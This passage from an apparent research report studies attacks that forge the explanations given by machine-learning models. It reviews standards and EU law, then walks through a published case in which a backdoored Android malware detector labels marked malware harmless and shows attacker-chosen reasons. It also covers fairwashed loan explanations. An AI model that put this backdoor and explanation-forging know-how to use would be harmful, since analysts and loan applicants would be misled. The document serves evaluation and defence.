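| NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on AI (US) | voluntary guidance, March 2025 edition | no separate category for attacks on them | covers attacks on availability, integrity and privacy |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | voluntary technical specification, 2025 | describes aims and methods of explainability | sets no test for manipulated explanations |
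| ISO/IEC 24029, parts 1 and 2 | voluntary technical report (2021) and standard (2023) | not its main subject | describes ways to assess the robustness of neural networks |
| EU AI Act | binding law, in force since August 2024, with duties that start in stages | transparency for high-risk systems and a right to an explanation | requires high-risk systems to resist attacks by outsiders |

NIST, the US standards agency, has a category for integrity attacks, which make a system produce wrong outputs, and attacks on explanations could fall under it. NIST's separate *Four Principles of Explainable AI* (2021) includes the principle that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. A fairwashed explanation violates this principle, but the document provides no test for detecting one.

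The AI Act matters most for the bank because it classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. When a decision seriously affects someone, Article 86 gives them the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the organisation that used the system, in this case the bank. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

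Article 15 covers robustness and security, and requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. A regulator could treat an explanation as an output, and the article would then cover a broker who manipulates one. But the article describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make the model commit a mistake, and a prediction-preserving attack may not fit that description because it leaves the prediction correct.

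Article 15 offers little help if the bank itself builds a model that hides discrimination from SHAP, because the bank isn't an unauthorised third party. The false reason would probably fall short of Article 86, but the applicant would first have to discover that it was false.

The timing is also a problem. Most requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

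The Act leaves technical details to European standards. BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, wrote *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025) partly for experts on the committees drafting those standards. In it, BSI questions whether post-hoc explanation methods are secure and reliable enough for assessing AI products or protecting consumers.

One can reasonably argue against simply adding a robustness requirement to the law, because researchers haven't agreed on a definition of robustness and a company could meet a stability requirement by giving everyone the same explanation. A requirement that explanations match the model's behaviour would be harder to evade, provided someone outside the company can check compliance.

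European data protection law already partly provides this. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people in this position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. If the company claims the details are trade secrets, it must show them to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. That court or authority could compare the explanation with the model, which a customer cannot do, but the ruling doesn't specify how to test whether the two match.

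## What would a complete evaluation look like in one realistic case?

Android malware detection is a good test case because the model has real adversaries and its explanations are short lists that a person can read. Noppel describes an attack in this setting in enough detail to fill in most of an evaluation report. The case study first appeared in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022).

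The model is a neural network that labels apps as malware or harmless. It uses the same features as Drebin, a 2014 malware detector that inspects an app's files without running them. The features include the permissions the app requests and the functions it calls. A gradient map scores each feature, and the analyst sees the highest-scoring ones.

The attacker has planted a backdoor in the model. When an app contains the secret marker, the model labels it harmless, and the explanation lists features typical of harmless apps.

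### The report, filled in

| Field | Entry for the Drebin case study |
|---|---|
| Reader | a malware analyst who can easily examine about ten features |
| Purpose of the explanation | judging whether the model's label is right |
| Attack type and aim | dual: malware gets the label "harmless" and ten chosen features as reasons |
| Attacker's access | full control of training, and the ability to add a marker to apps |
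| What must stay intact | labels and explanations for normal apps; the malware's own functions |
| Data | 129,728 apps, of which 12,735 are malware; training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 |
| Model and explanation method | network with two hidden layers of 200 units; gradient maps only |
| Prediction measures | F1, precision, recall, and the share of altered malware labelled harmless |
| Explanation measure | overlap of the ten highest-scoring features |
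| Repetitions | ten manipulated models, all made from one original |
| Baselines | the original model's labels, but nothing comparable for explanations |
| Defences | none tested on these data |
| Test on people | none |

Splitting the data by date matters because a deployed detector has to classify apps that didn't exist when it was trained. A random split would let it train on apps newer than some of those in the test set.

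Accuracy would be a poor measure here. About 90 per cent of the apps are harmless, so a model that called every app harmless would be 90 per cent accurate and catch no malware. Noppel therefore used F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged apps that really are malware) and recall R (the share of malware that the model flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

### What F1 hides

| | Original model, normal apps | Manipulated models, normal apps | Manipulated models, altered apps |
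|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.679 | 0.672 | 0.001 |
| Precision | 0.659 | 0.574 | 1.000 |
| Recall | 0.700 | 0.810 | 0.000 |
| Top-ten overlap | – | 0.883 with the original explanations | 0.999 with the attacker's list |

F1 on normal apps barely changed because a 0.085 fall in precision almost cancelled out a 0.110 rise in recall. A company that checked only F1 would probably accept the manipulated model.

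An analyst would notice the difference as extra work. For every 1,000 malware apps, the original model catches 700 and raises about 700 × (1/0.659 − 1) ≈ 362 false alarms. The manipulated models catch 810 and raise about 601 false alarms, two-thirds more. Noppel writes that the new models favour the label "harmless", but by these figures the opposite is true for normal apps.

The fall in precision is probably not due to chance. Precision had a standard deviation of 0.09 across the ten runs, so the standard error is about 0.028, a third of the fall. F1 also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.07. An attacker needs only one good model, so the report should include the best run as well as the average.

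The attack on altered apps looks perfect, since all the malware passed as harmless. But the original model already missed about 30 per cent of malware with the marker, so the attack accounts for the other 70. (The precision of 1.000 means little, because the manipulated models flagged almost none of these apps.)

The explanation result also needs a baseline. In the one example that Noppel prints, three of the attacker's ten features were already in the app's normal top ten. If that is typical, the overlap rose from 0.3 to 0.999. The overlap also does not reflect whether a feature counted for or against malware, although the printed list shows this by colour.

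On normal apps, slightly more than one of the ten features changed on average. Ordinary retraining might change just as many, and researchers could check this with little computation because the network is so small.

### Would an analyst see the explanation?

Analysts mostly investigate alerts, and an app labelled harmless doesn't raise one. Forging the explanation for that label helps the attacker only if someone checks apps the model has cleared, so the evaluation should specify who does this, such as a reviewer who samples them or an investigator who responds to a complaint.

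A prediction-preserving attack is more realistic when the analyst reads only alerts. The model would still flag the malware, but the explanation would look harmless, and the analyst might dismiss the alert as a false alarm. That would be an easy error to make, because false alarms make up 34 per cent of the original model's alerts and 43 per cent of those from the manipulated models. Noppel didn't test this attack on the Drebin data.

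The analyst may not see a list of features. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) names poor integration with analysts' tools as one of the main barriers to using explanations, along with formats that don't match the concepts analysts work with. Researchers should check what analysts see on screen before choosing an explanation measure.

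### Filling the gaps

#### A study with analysts

In *SoK*, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues found user studies in only 14 per cent of the cases they reviewed, so this gap is common in security research. Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023) show in *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* that recruiting enough people is possible. In their study, 38 experts and 72 novices classified 20 Windows files using reports on each file's contents and behaviour. The experts averaged 16.1 correct answers in 29 minutes, and the novices 13.7 in 44 minutes.

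One of the files comes close to testing a forged all-clear. It was malware, but the researchers had changed its antivirus results to show no detections. All 28 experts who looked at these results still recognised the malware, as did 49 of 61 novices. More participants made mistakes when several antivirus programs wrongly flagged a harmless file, which 23 of 28 experts but only 20 of 61 novices classified correctly.

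This is weak evidence, with one file in each direction and no forged explanations, but it suggests that experts can see through false reassurance when they have other evidence. The experts in the study relied more on what a program did when it ran than on the contents of its file, and Drebin's features describe only the contents. A fair test should therefore also let analysts see an app's behaviour.

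The study needs one version with a forged explanation, one with an honest explanation and one with no explanation. The honest explanation should come from a model with an ordinary backdoor, which changes only the label. It might list the marker among the main reasons and reveal the attack, as happened with images.

Each analyst could see all three versions on different apps, which requires fewer people than separate groups. Suppose everyone judges m = 4 wrongly labelled apps per version, and the correlation ρ between one person's answers is 0.2. To detect a rise from 30 to 45 per cent in accepted wrong labels, with the same significance level and power as before, the study needs about

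159.4 × (1 − ρ) / m = 159.4 × 0.8 / 4 ≈ 32 analysts.

This assumes that a trusting person is equally trusting with all three versions. With 24 correctly labelled apps added, each analyst would judge 36 apps, which would take about 52 minutes at the experts' pace, or 28 hours in total for all 32 analysts. Preparation, ethical approval and recruitment would probably take another two or three months. Some of the apps should have a short time limit, since Aonzo and colleagues cite a finding that professionals often classify a file in under 30 seconds.

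The study should record whether the explanation changes an analyst's mind. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) did this with 12 analysts and 12 graduate students, who each judged 16 security alerts. They changed their first judgement in 12 to 23 per cent of cases, depending on the type of explanation. Every version included an explanation or confidence display, so the experiment can't show what people would have done without one. *ContextBuddy* (2025), which showed participants SHAP scores for security alerts, included a condition without AI support.

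The evaluation could start with a few interviews, which might take only a week or two. For *SoK*, a 2023 review of explanations in security analytics, Bhusal and colleagues showed a malware expert the top ten features that eight explanation methods gave for malicious PDF files. The expert immediately said they would use only methods that ranked a particular image-related feature first. If other experts also judge explanations by their own expectations, an attacker could exploit this by forging a list that matches those expectations.

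#### Newer apps

The test apps are about ten years old. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) provide just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025 with the same kind of features. They trained a neural network on apps from 2013 and 2014. Its F1 was 0.97 on apps from the same period, 0.57 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 0.48 on those from 2018 to 2025.

This decline matters for the attack too, because a company would have to retrain its detector regularly, and retraining might remove the backdoor. Researchers could retrain the manipulated model on each new year of apps and record how long the backdoor lasts. They should also check whether the attacker's list still looks normal, since the features of harmless apps change over time.

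About 37 per cent of the LAMDA apps are malware, compared with 10 per cent in the case study, and this difference alone would change precision. A detector that catches 70 per cent of malware and flags 4 per cent of harmless apps has a precision of 0.66 when 10 per cent of apps are malware, but 0.91 when 37 per cent are. Researchers would need to leave out some of the LAMDA malware to make the results comparable. Haque and colleagues dropped apps that only one to three antivirus programs had flagged, which are probably the ones that most need an analyst.

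*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) covers 858,859 apps and also includes features recorded while running them, which would suit the study with analysts. Some of these features are numerical codes that nobody can read, so the analysts would need the original behaviour reports. Since both datasets come with prepared features and the Drebin network is small, one researcher could probably repeat the case study in two or three weeks.

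#### The attacker's access to training

Noppel's attacker could sell a manipulated model, run a service that trains models for others, or break into a company and replace its model. A security company that trains its own detector is exposed only to the break-in.

Researchers could interview the people responsible for detection models at about a dozen security companies. They would ask where the models come from, who can replace them, and whether anyone compares a new model's labels with the old one's. The interviews would take roughly a month and show which attack routes are worth testing.

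A second study could give the attacker less access. Noppel describes related attacks on LIME and SHAP that worked by poisoning the training data alone, but he and his colleagues tested them on photographs and criminal records. Repeating the Drebin attack with only a small share of poisoned apps would show whether outsiders who submit apps for training are a threat. With the data already prepared, this might add a week or two.

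#### Defences for malware data

Noppel tested his defences against backdoors on images, and some don't carry over directly. SmoothGrad adds noise to pixel values, but an app either requests a permission or doesn't, so researchers would have to add or remove features at random instead. Grad-CAM needs a convolutional network, and this model isn't one, so a defence that combines several explanation methods would have to use others, such as integrated gradients and LIME.

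*PBP* (2024), a method for removing backdoors from malware classifiers after training, is an obvious candidate. A fair test would compare it with just training the model further on trusted apps, and would include an attacker who expects PBP to be used. A minimum test should take a few days, far less than the 1,000 hours estimated for images, because the network is much smaller and Noppel trained the backdoor into it in only five passes through the data.

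### The blank report

The same form works for a rejected loan applicant, but most entries change because the attacker is now the lender and the reader is a novice.

Checking that the decisions stay the same is less useful here because LIME explains the model's probabilities, while the applicant receives only a decision. Noppel points out that two models can make identical decisions and still get very different LIME explanations because their probabilities differ. An auditor should compare the probabilities as well.

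| Field | What to enter | What changes for a loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | what the attack or defence achieves, and for whom | a false reason stops applicants from contesting a rejection |
| Reader | unaided accuracy, time, other evidence, power to act | a novice with one explanation, more time and little power |
| Purpose | the decision that depends on the explanation | contesting the rejection or improving the application |
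| Attacker | who it is, what access they have, why that is plausible | the lender, who controls the model and the explanation |
| Attack type and aim | which outputs change, and towards what | only the explanation changes, to a reason the applicant won't dispute |
| What must stay intact | conditions, and the inputs used to check them | the lender's decisions, and any facts the applicant can check |
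| Data | dates, share of each class, how the data were split | recent loan applications, with group membership for auditing |
| Model and explanation method | exact versions and settings | the lender's own, often model-agnostic |
| Prediction measures | at least two, on normal and altered inputs | approval rates by group, and agreement in decisions and probabilities |
| Explanation measure | a distance that fits what the reader sees | how often the main reason changes, and whether it is true of the model |
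| Baselines | results without the attack and with ordinary variation | the same explanation method run again with a new random seed |
| Repetitions | number of runs, average, spread, best and worst | no change |
| Defence | adaptive attack, simple alternative, side effects, cost | include pairs of applications that differ in one feature |
| Test on people | participants, comparison groups, outcome | lay people, and whether they contest the decision |
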